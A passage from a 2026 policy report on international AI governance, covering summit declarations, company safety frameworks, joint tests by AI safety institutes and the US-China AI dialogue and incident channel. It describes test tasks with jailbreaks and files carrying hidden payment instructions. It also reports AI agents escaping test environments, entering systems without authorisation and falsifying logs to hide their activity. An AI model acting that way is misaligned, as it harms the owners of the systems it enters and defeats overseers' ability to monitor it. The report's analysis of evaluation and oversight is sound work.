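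| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 states, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | No leading AI power | No commitment |

Counts of the New Delhi Declaration's endorsers range from 88 to 92 because some states joined late. The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after the summit.

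The number of signatories has tripled since Bletchley, while the language on severe risk has almost disappeared. Governments may have weakened the language to gain signatures, and the American signature in New Delhi fits that explanation. The hosts' priorities could also explain the change, because each host chose the agenda, and France and India cared more about access to AI than Britain did. So could the change of American administration between Seoul and Paris. A host with Britain's priorities might have obtained stronger language, although probably from fewer governments.

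### What companies promised in Seoul

The most demanding text from the Seoul summit is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen AI companies signed and four more joined later. Most of the twenty are American, but they include Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI from China, Mistral from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Samsung and Naver from South Korea.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and explain how the company would keep its models below them. If mitigation could not keep a model below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy it. On paper this demands more than any commitment the governments made, since a firm that honoured it might have to abandon a product it had invested billions of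 dollars in.

Each company, however, sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them. The companies agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and to take input from trusted actors, including their home governments, when defining thresholds. They also agreed to report publicly on how they were implementing the commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. No outside body gained the right to inspect a company or to rule that it had violated the commitments.

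Later reviews found partial compliance. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025, which leaves eight of the twenty signatories without one. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored those twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored only 52 percent. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities that would make them pause development. The criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so a low score shows that a framework is weak but does not prove that the company breached its pledge.

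In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians wrote that Google had violated the Seoul commitments by releasing its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, weeks before it published detailed safety information. Google replied that it was fulfilling them. The company had called the March release experimental, and the Seoul text leaves unclear whether an experimental release counts as deployment. The dispute went no further because no body existed to rule on it.

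At New Delhi the companies made different pledges, about sharing data on how people use AI (Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026)). They did not withdraw the Seoul commitments, but no summit has set a new deadline for them or arranged a review.

### The institutes and their network

Joint testing has continued with less publicity. Britain and the United States announced the first national AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed. In November 2024 the institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the UK government announced that the network had changed its name to the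 International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and that Britain would coordinate it.

The network's members say they aim to build a shared scientific understanding of how to measure and evaluate advanced AI. The network does not license models, set limits on them or decide what a government should do about a bad result. Dropping "safety" from the name made this limited role clearer and made the network easier to support for governments that had grown wary of the word.

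The institutes have published three joint tests, and in all of them they were mainly testing their own methods.

**The pilot, November 2024.** The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on three public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, so a model that invents answers loses marks. Only the American team ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages. It found that the model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The scores on the two shared benchmarks come from the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024):

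| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (first result: 89.9) | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The three teams had given the model eight worked examples for each mathematics problem and asked it to reason step by step, and two of them had used identical examples. Singapore's first score was still 6.5 points below the American one. The teams exchanged code and transcripts and found that they had set different maximum lengths for the model's reasoning and extracted the final answer from its text in different ways. After Singapore corrected its set-up, its score nearly matched the American one.

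The F1 scores on SQuAD2.0, which combine how much of a model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it gives, differed for another reason. The American team had spent time improving its instructions for this benchmark and had asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the other two gave basic instructions. All three measured real performance, which depends on how hard the tester tries to draw it out. If an agreement required extra safeguards for any model that scored 80 or more, the same model would need them if the American institute tested it but not if either of the others did. A government that wanted to spare its own companies could comply with the agreement while putting little effort into its tests.

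**Ten languages, February 2025.** In their next exercise, the institutes tested whether models' safeguards hold up in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The full English set had 699 prompts on five topics: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to bypass a model's safeguards). The Singapore institute ran the models in all ten languages. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests independently. Staff at each institute translated or checked prompts and judged the answers in one to three languages.

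The institutes did not reveal which model was which. On average, human judges found 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Results in other languages were generally slightly below those in English, staying within about 10 to 15 percent. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest. At least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half the jailbreaking prompts in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, English unexpectedly scored below other languages.

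The institutes also had another AI model judge every answer, because human judges are slow and expensive. Its judgements differed from the human ones on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers, 15.0 percent of the Telugu and 10.6 percent of the Mandarin. Its typical error was to accept an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair, and the tested model described the requirements and advised consulting a professional. The automated judge accepted this answer, but the human judge did not. The published scores are based on the human judgements. Using only the automated judge would have been cheaper, but its errors would have been as large as the differences between languages that the test was meant to measure.

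Several things make the scores hard to compare across languages. The institutes ran the tests only once in each language, and few people checked each other's judgements. Canada, which handled Cantonese, translated only 148 prompts. Its staff judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts no longer tested what they were meant to test. One was meant to get the model to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016. The same answer can therefore be a failure in one country and harmless in another, and better statistics will not remove that difference.

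An AI agent plans and carries out tasks with software tools, so testers have to examine what it does as well as what it writes. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-part exercise from July 2025. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, and Britain led tests on cybersecurity. The institutes assembled 158 tasks for the Singapore-led part, half on each risk. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests in which a file contained hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group of requests was merely careless, such as one to post a batch of messages when one of them contained a password.

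Two unnamed models acted as agents, a larger closed model and a smaller one with openly available weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Two other models judged the results alongside humans. An agent passed a harmful task only if it refused outright. It failed a harmless task if it refused, so it could not score well by refusing everything.

Seah and colleagues treat the scores as secondary to the question of how to test agents. Many available benchmarks were designed for chat, so the institutes had to rewrite questions about how to do something as instructions to do it. They replaced real tools with simulated ones to avoid causing actual harm, which made the tests somewhat less realistic. Some benchmarks had used another AI model to simulate the tools, but its responses varied from run to run, so the institutes wrote fixed ones by hand. They also had to decide how much of each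 tool's code to translate. Each of these choices can change a score, and another team could reasonably have chosen differently.

### What members give and receive

Members of the network contribute unequally. Singapore has run most of the tests and supplied Moonshot, its open-source testing software. Britain has contributed a second testing platform, Inspect, and led the work on cybersecurity. Japan helped lead the later exercises, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, and the department's page on the multilingual test. France contributed tasks on hidden instructions, and both France and South Korea ran their own variations on the agent test. The United States remains a member and helped lead the pilot, but it is not listed as a participant in the multilingual or agent tests.

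Kenya, the only African member, judged answers in Kiswahili for the multilingual test and wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent test, including some on phishing and impersonation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the documented role of every member in the three exercises. It distinguishes the authority to decide what a test measures from control over the computing power, money and model access needed to run it. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, and no document shows Kenya running one. Adan and colleagues concede that this does not show whether Kenya could have repeated the tests alone. But most of the other members that contributed mainly translation and judging are wealthy, so African shortages alone do not explain the division of labour.

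Under an international agreement, an institute that cannot run a test must trust another institute's result. It shares authorship of the report but cannot verify the findings. A smaller member might still accept this arrangement in return for staff training and some influence over methods, which is how diffuse reciprocity usually works.

Members most reliably receive methods from the network. In the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network set out its members' agreed principles, which are that evaluators should state in advance what a test is for, report their choices in enough detail for others to repeat it, and estimate uncertainty. The institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members completed a first guidance document by their 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guidance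 covers the points on which the pilot had gone wrong: how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full ability and find errors in a test.

Membership brings much less access. Anyone could download the models in the pilot and the multilingual test, and the one closed model among the agents appears to have been only a tool for studying methods. Access to unreleased models depends on agreements between individual developers and governments. The American and British institutes have had such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme that would give the US government up to 30 days with a frontier model before release, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026). The other nine members have no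 claim to what the US government finds.

Confidential findings are the hardest to share. A test that shows how a model helps with a biological weapon is dangerous to publish, and a developer could train a model to pass any test whose questions leaked. Canada's institute has argued for openness about purposes and methods combined with "selective disclosure", which means withholding hazardous test material and successful jailbreaks. This is sensible advice on what to tell the public, but it does not cover what members of the network should tell each other, and the network's published mandate does not require them to pass on warnings.

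### China's absence

China signed the summit declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi but has never belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes. The models named in the network's joint tests are American or French. The institutes tested models in Mandarin and Cantonese using Australian and Canadian staff, and no Chinese institution took part.

Members can work around part of this gap because Chinese developers release many of their strongest models openly, and any institute can download and test those. But institutes have no access to Chinese models before release or to models that are never published, and they do not learn what Chinese evaluators have found with their own methods. The Geneva Centre's opinion article argues that the major powers are converging on the same short list of dangers. As evidence, it cites the framework of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the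 Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI, which requires testing for extreme risks before release, and Chinese technical standards that are moving in the same direction.

Countries can share a list of dangers and still be far from measuring them the same way. Three friendly institutes that met weekly still produced scores more than nine points apart on one benchmark. If an American and a Chinese institute disagreed by that much about whether a model could help build a weapon, each would have reason to suspect the other of bad faith, and neither could simply ask for the other's code. Any exchange of testing practice between them now depends on the separate dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026.

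One argument for keeping the network's current membership is that members exchange code and discuss failures freely because most of them already cooperate on defence or intelligence. If China joined, they would probably withhold their work on cyberattacks and weapons, where shared evaluation is most useful. A wider group could still agree on harmless matters, such as how to report uncertainty or how many times to run a test. An agreement that limited both Chinese and US developers would need shared methods like these, because each side would have to accept the other's measurements or repeat them.

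### OpenAI's proposal for common standards

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed building on the institutes' work and called on the United States to lead other countries in writing global technical standards for frontier AI. OpenAI's main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over more and more of the work of developing their successors. The company says that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe.

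The standards would cover three areas, according to *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026). Developers would measure progress towards self-improvement, including how much research AI systems carry out on their own inside a company. Rules for human oversight would set out, for example, which automated research should trigger an immediate human review. Countries would classify and report incidents on a common scale of severity. NDTV Profit adds that OpenAI wants secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to warn each other of new vulnerabilities.

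The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as the US institute is now called, would run the process with national industry bodies. OpenAI proposes building on existing institutes and lists ten countries that have one, including Germany and India, although neither belongs to the network in its own right. National governments would decide whether to write the standards into law. OpenAI rules out using the standards as licences, mandatory reviews before release or approval requirements.

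OpenAI wants common standards because it worries that national rules on evaluation and reporting will fragment, that countries acting alone cannot solve a collective problem, and that few of them have the necessary expertise, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). These reasons have little to do with the company's own convenience. Its case for American leadership is more partisan and would have little appeal for the Chinese government. In passages quoted in Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards*, OpenAI argues that leading now will decide whether the United States shapes the global framework, and that failing to lead may weaken its networks with allies.

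OpenAI had backed more ambitious arrangements earlier in the year. In May it supported a US-led global body with China as a member (The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026)). In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an international forum that would make AI technology available to the countries and companies that followed its rules (SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026)). That would be specific reciprocity, with access as the reward for compliance. The September plan offers governments no comparable reward for adopting its standards, which are voluntary.

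The obvious objection is that OpenAI is proposing the terms of its own oversight. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, noted that OpenAI's earlier blueprint for federal law offered a complete framework while Washington was still searching for an approach. Whoever writes the first draft determines much of what the others debate. OpenAI also has a financial interest, since it is preparing to go public and a licensing system could delay its products.

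Some evidence suggests that OpenAI is not simply trying to avoid regulation. Earlier in September it asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessments and incident reporting (ThePrint). The legal duty to report would cover the kind of incident its own models had just been involved in (The Next Web, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The company has separately pledged to advocate common approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Developers also know things about automated research that government institutes cannot yet find out for themselves, so a standard written without them might measure the wrong thing.

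The exclusions apply only to the standards, so a government that adopted the standards could still make them a condition of a licence under its own law. OpenAI's plan does not create any international right to examine a model before its release or to delay the release. The Trump administration's voluntary testing scheme also rules out mandatory licensing, so OpenAI is asking the United States to promote abroad roughly what it already accepts at home. That makes the plan easier to adopt, but adopting it would change little in the United States, which has the most frontier developers.

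A more practical weakness is that only the company can calculate what proportion of its research AI systems carry out, using its own records and its own definition of research. Two developers could report very different figures for similar work, much as the three institutes did when they tested a single model. The institutes found their errors because they could read each other's code and transcripts. OpenAI's standards would need to give outside evaluators the same access before another government could rely on the figures.

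## The United States and China: a dialogue and an incident channel

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable AI models, so an agreement that left out either country would cover only part of the frontier. Officials from the two governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and their presidents discussed the subject at three meetings in 2026. The two countries have agreed to keep talking and to set up an incident channel, a standing line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Neither government has accepted any limit on what its companies may develop.

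### From Geneva to Beijing

In November 2023 the US and Chinese governments recognised a need for formal talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes modest. An official from the White House National Security Council and one from the State Department led the American side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials.

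The two teams also wanted different things. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China saw the talks largely as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, as it had earlier climate talks. The Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks. Simply holding the talks therefore gives China some of what it wants, but the United States needs them to produce results.

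Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society, writing before the new dialogue began, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The commitment changes little unless one country had been planning to automate that decision, and neither can check what the other's command system does.

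The Geneva channel lapsed when the American administration changed, which Asia Society attributes mainly to how the channel was staffed. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes a person who had urged the incoming Trump team to revive it and who said the team showed little interest. That changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's powerful new model, Mythos, alarmed officials in both capitals. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the two sides quietly discussed talks on an emergency channel.

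*Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports from the Chinese side that Trump and Xi agreed at the Beijing summit that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. The American list of results, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, farm goods, rare earths and two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, but does not mention AI. Chips still attracted attention. An analysis from Fudan University recounts that Jensen Huang, then head of the chip designer Nvidia, was missing from the first list of business leaders travelling with Trump but boarded the president's plane at a refuelling stop in Alaska.

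In July, several sources told Reuters that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side in AI talks planned for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the officials to try to agree on basic terms, such as what defines a frontier model. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks. In Fearon's bargaining model, states settle sooner when the lack of an agreement hurts them more, and Mythos may have increased that harm. But the long gap between talks seems to have resulted more from American indifference than from haggling over terms.

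### Two texts from Washington

Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington and focused on creating the channel. The two sides had already discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to concern national security, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). Trump publicly lowered expectations, writing that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

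Xi was more forthcoming when they met on 24 September. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he called for joint work against the misuse of AI and for keeping it under human control. He also said the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", which was probably at least in part a complaint about American limits on chip sales.

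Each government then published its own account of what they had agreed. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September. The Chinese list followed a day later and is reproduced in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh item on that list. The American wording below comes from Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and from Khaleej Times.

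| Point | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say SI rather than AI | No mention |
| Next exchange | By November | In November 2026 |
| Channel | Bilateral, for SI incidents | Bilateral, for AI incidents |
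| Which incidents trigger an alert | Undefined | Undefined |
| Who staffs the channel | Undefined | Undefined |
| What information an alert contains | Undefined | Undefined |
| How the recipient responds | Undefined | Undefined |

"Super intelligence" (SI) is the Trump administration's name for advanced AI and does not necessarily mean AI beyond human ability. China's Foreign Ministry declined to adopt the term but did not contradict Trump. A spokesperson said that Beijing "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could keep discussing the matter as the technology developed (Mint's *US-China AI hotline*). The disagreement may be harmless, since both governments appear to mean the same technology, but they have not defined either term. If a simple program that routes electricity failed and caused a blackout in both countries, Chinese officials might treat it as an AI incident while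 American officials doubted that it counted as an SI incident.

The dates also differ slightly, since an October meeting would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese. Both governments refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests they counted the September talks as an earlier one.

These documents are weaker than the summit declarations of the previous three years because the two governments did not publish a common text. Their accounts set no duration, exit terms or means of verification, although American, Chinese and other researchers published a joint paper on verification that November. A government that stopped answering the channel would break a general promise but no specific rule.

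The two sides also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. A Chinese spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called it an "important pathway" for global governance of AI and wanted the United Nations to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Bessent has suggested more limited talks on how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control and how to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities from spreading to non-state actors.

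### One alert, from the company to the other government

Suppose an American developer is training an AI agent to find weaknesses in software. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday in California, an engineer notices that the agent left its test environment eleven hours earlier and entered the computers of a hospital group in Chengdu. It has copied some passwords but damaged nothing. In a similar real case, OpenAI said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026 (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

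The engineer first has to find out what happened, which may take days because the agent's own records may be false. VOA, the American broadcaster, reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The two governments have not agreed on how soon a company should report an incident or how sure it must be.

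The next step is for the company to tell its own government, but the September texts place no duty on companies. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such a duty, a company that fears lawsuits or bad publicity may prefer to finish its own inquiry before reporting the incident.

Officials in Washington must then decide whether the case is serious enough to report to China. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. The negotiators had earlier discussed incidents at the level of national security. These three tests would sort some plausible incidents as follows:

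| Hypothetical incident | Unauthorised access | Serious harm | National security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent copies passwords at a hospital, no damage | Alert | No alert | Probably no alert |
| Agent shuts the hospital down | Alert | Alert | Perhaps |
| Agent enters a military network, no damage | Alert | No alert | Alert |
| Model proves able to help design a pathogen in a laboratory test | No alert | No alert | Perhaps |

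Chan's test would keep reports of minor intrusions from filling the channel, but the first alert might come only after people had been hurt. Triolo's test would give earlier warning but produce many more messages. Neither would cover the pathogen result, which might be the most important of the four for the other government to know about.

If Washington decides to alert Beijing, where it is now early Saturday evening, someone has to send the message and someone has to read it. No one has said publicly who these people are. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. The two militaries have separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, so an incident involving an agent in a military network might fall under both channels. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, believes that both countries' leaders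 should quickly be told of any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

Deciding what the message should say is harder. The hospital needs to know which accounts the agent used and how to shut it out. But a full description of the agent's methods would show Chinese officials what an American model can do and perhaps reveal an unknown software flaw that they could use elsewhere. Chan told EconoTimes that cooperation might start with limited technical information that does not reveal sensitive details. For this incident, that could mean naming the affected accounts without identifying the model.

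Chinese analysts may already have noticed the intrusion and be wondering whether it is an attack. Suppose they put the chance of an attack at 20 percent and believe that Washington would report 80 percent of accidents and falsely claim an accident after 20 percent of attacks. By Bayes' rule, an alert would lower their estimate to about 6 percent, and silence would raise it to 50 percent.

If Washington has set a higher threshold than Beijing assumes and reports only 30 percent of accidents, silence should raise the estimate only to 22 percent. The Chinese analysts, unaware of the threshold, would still conclude 50 percent. A channel with no agreed trigger can therefore make silence look more suspicious than it did before the channel existed. And if a government that had launched an attack would claim an accident as often as an honest government reports one, an alert would give the analysts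 no information.

The two governments have also not agreed on what the recipient of an alert should do. Beijing might acknowledge the message, share its own logs, postpone retaliation until it had more facts, or publish the alert to embarrass Washington. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article described by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria for giving notice and responding to it, one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

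Despite these gaps, the channel faces a smaller enforcement problem than most agreements. When a runaway agent is already inside the other country's computers, the country it came from has a reason to explain before the other side draws the wrong conclusion, even without a threat of punishment. But the other government would probably not learn of an incident that never left the laboratory, so a duty to report one would depend on trust.

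Identical duties may also affect the two countries unequally. The escapes that VOA and EconoTimes describe all involved one American company's models, perhaps partly because American companies and their victims have disclosed such incidents. If this pattern continued, the United States would send most of the warnings, and some Americans would object that China was learning about their laboratories without giving anything in return.

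### Tariffs in the bargain and chips outside it

On 10 November, before leaving for China, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China usually says "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and in May the White House wrote "fairness and reciprocity", without "respect". All three versions include "reciprocity", but the governments mean somewhat different things by the other words. "Balance" may well have referred to trade, since Bessent complained about the American trade deficit in the same speech. "Respect" plausibly refers to China's long-standing wish for Washington to treat it as an equal.

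Trade provides the clearest example of specific reciprocity. In September the two governments agreed to lower tariffs on 30 billion dollars' worth of non-sensitive goods in each direction (CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*). Negotiators can agree on such a figure because each side can claim an even exchange at home. The United States sells less to China than it buys, however, so 30 billion dollars is a larger share of American exports to China than of Chinese exports to the United States. The benefit also depends on the size of each cut. Lowering a tariff by ten percentage points on 30 billion dollars of goods saves traders 3 billion dollars a year, and lowering it by five saves 1.5 billion.

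AI has no comparable unit. Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither subject. If the exchange took place, the two sides would find it hard to compare what each had taught the other. Equal membership of a channel is simpler, and the United States and the Soviet Union likewise accepted identical duties under the 1963 hotline agreement.

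Chips are the most obvious thing China would want in return for a larger concession, but Washington has kept them out of the bargaining. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. The meeting went ahead, although China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the rules, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

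Bessent defended the separation in an interview on 20 November, saying that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese customers could buy under licence was still the second-tier H200, and they were ordering few (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He took the weak demand as a sign that China was trying to develop its own chips, and said China was "probably many years behind".

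If Bessent is right about the orders, letting China buy H200s would win few concessions from Beijing. Offering more advanced chips would win more, but selling them would reduce the lead he wants to protect. Trump said on 20 November that he would sell China only "older chips" and could accept selling none, but he acknowledged that China would then make its own (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026)). His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has favoured sales, while Bessent has taken a harder line on China.

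Keeping chips out of the AI talks helps both governments, because a dispute over export rules need not end an exchange about accidents. But it also leaves the dialogue with little to offer China beyond information and status. The separation is incomplete, because Bessent handles both trade and AI for the United States. A breakdown over tariffs would probably leave him with less time and goodwill for the incident channel.

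### Shenzhen and military decisions

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their wider relationship. Xinhua does not mention military decisions.

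Bessent gave a more specific account the next day in an interview with CNBC. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he described an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not.

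No joint text exists to settle which version is correct. VOA notes that the military understanding was not in any written statement released after the talks. Trump announced separately on 20 November that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", but did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The Chinese readout leaves out a commitment that an American minister announced, much as the White House's own list left out an AI dialogue that the Chinese government had announced in May.

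Chinese officials may have agreed to the broader principle and considered Bessent's paraphrase acceptable, or they may have preferred not to bind their armed forces in writing. Xi's general statement about human control fits either explanation, so Bessent's remarks are fair evidence that the subject came up but do little to establish a shared commitment.

Even a written version would need to define "involved". An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets chosen by a machine is involved in the decision, but hardly controls it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He added that China's military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. The American armed forces also have an interest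 in speed, so each side would worry that the other's machines were acting without human approval while its own officers waited for it. Foreign observers could not tell whether a military was waiting for that approval.

It is also unclear whether officials held the separate AI exchange planned for November. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that the governments had not announced a date for it. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions one.

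The presidents expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 (G20) summit, which Trump is hosting at his Doral resort in Miami. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington had stripped down the agenda and that sources saw the summit as a setting for the two leaders' talks. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The deadline may help negotiators finish a trade deal in Miami, but it could equally make the guardrails a lower priority, since farm purchases are easier to settle. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told The Straits Times that both sides might want to start with something easy, which could also build trust.

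### How much the relationship allows

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. In remarks reported by VOA, he argued that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Both countries therefore have reason to be wary of cooperation.

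Events in November mostly support McGuire. The governments published no further details about the channel, and Washington tightened its chip controls the same month. But Trump's announcement of joint guardrails counts somewhat against a fixed limit, because in September he had been reluctant to add any. WGCU connects the change with growing technology outages in the United States, which had led Trump to replace his cyber director. If domestic trouble can change a president's position within two months, a serious AI accident could too, though it could also lead the two governments to blame each other and end the talks.

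McGuire still thinks the dialogue could help each government understand the dangers of advanced AI and serve as a confidence-building measure, a modest step that makes rivals less likely to misjudge each other. The Center for International Security and Strategy at China's Tsinghua University makes a similar case, warning that where mistrust is already deep, governments could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic immediate goal was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what each can do about them within its own system.

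The channel can be useful even if it never leads to a treaty. If both countries made their companies report serious incidents so that they had information to share, each government would know more about its own laboratories, even if it never sent an alert. Sisson adds that a modest agreement could lay a foundation for later cooperation. Triolo thinks an incident channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but that its survival will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

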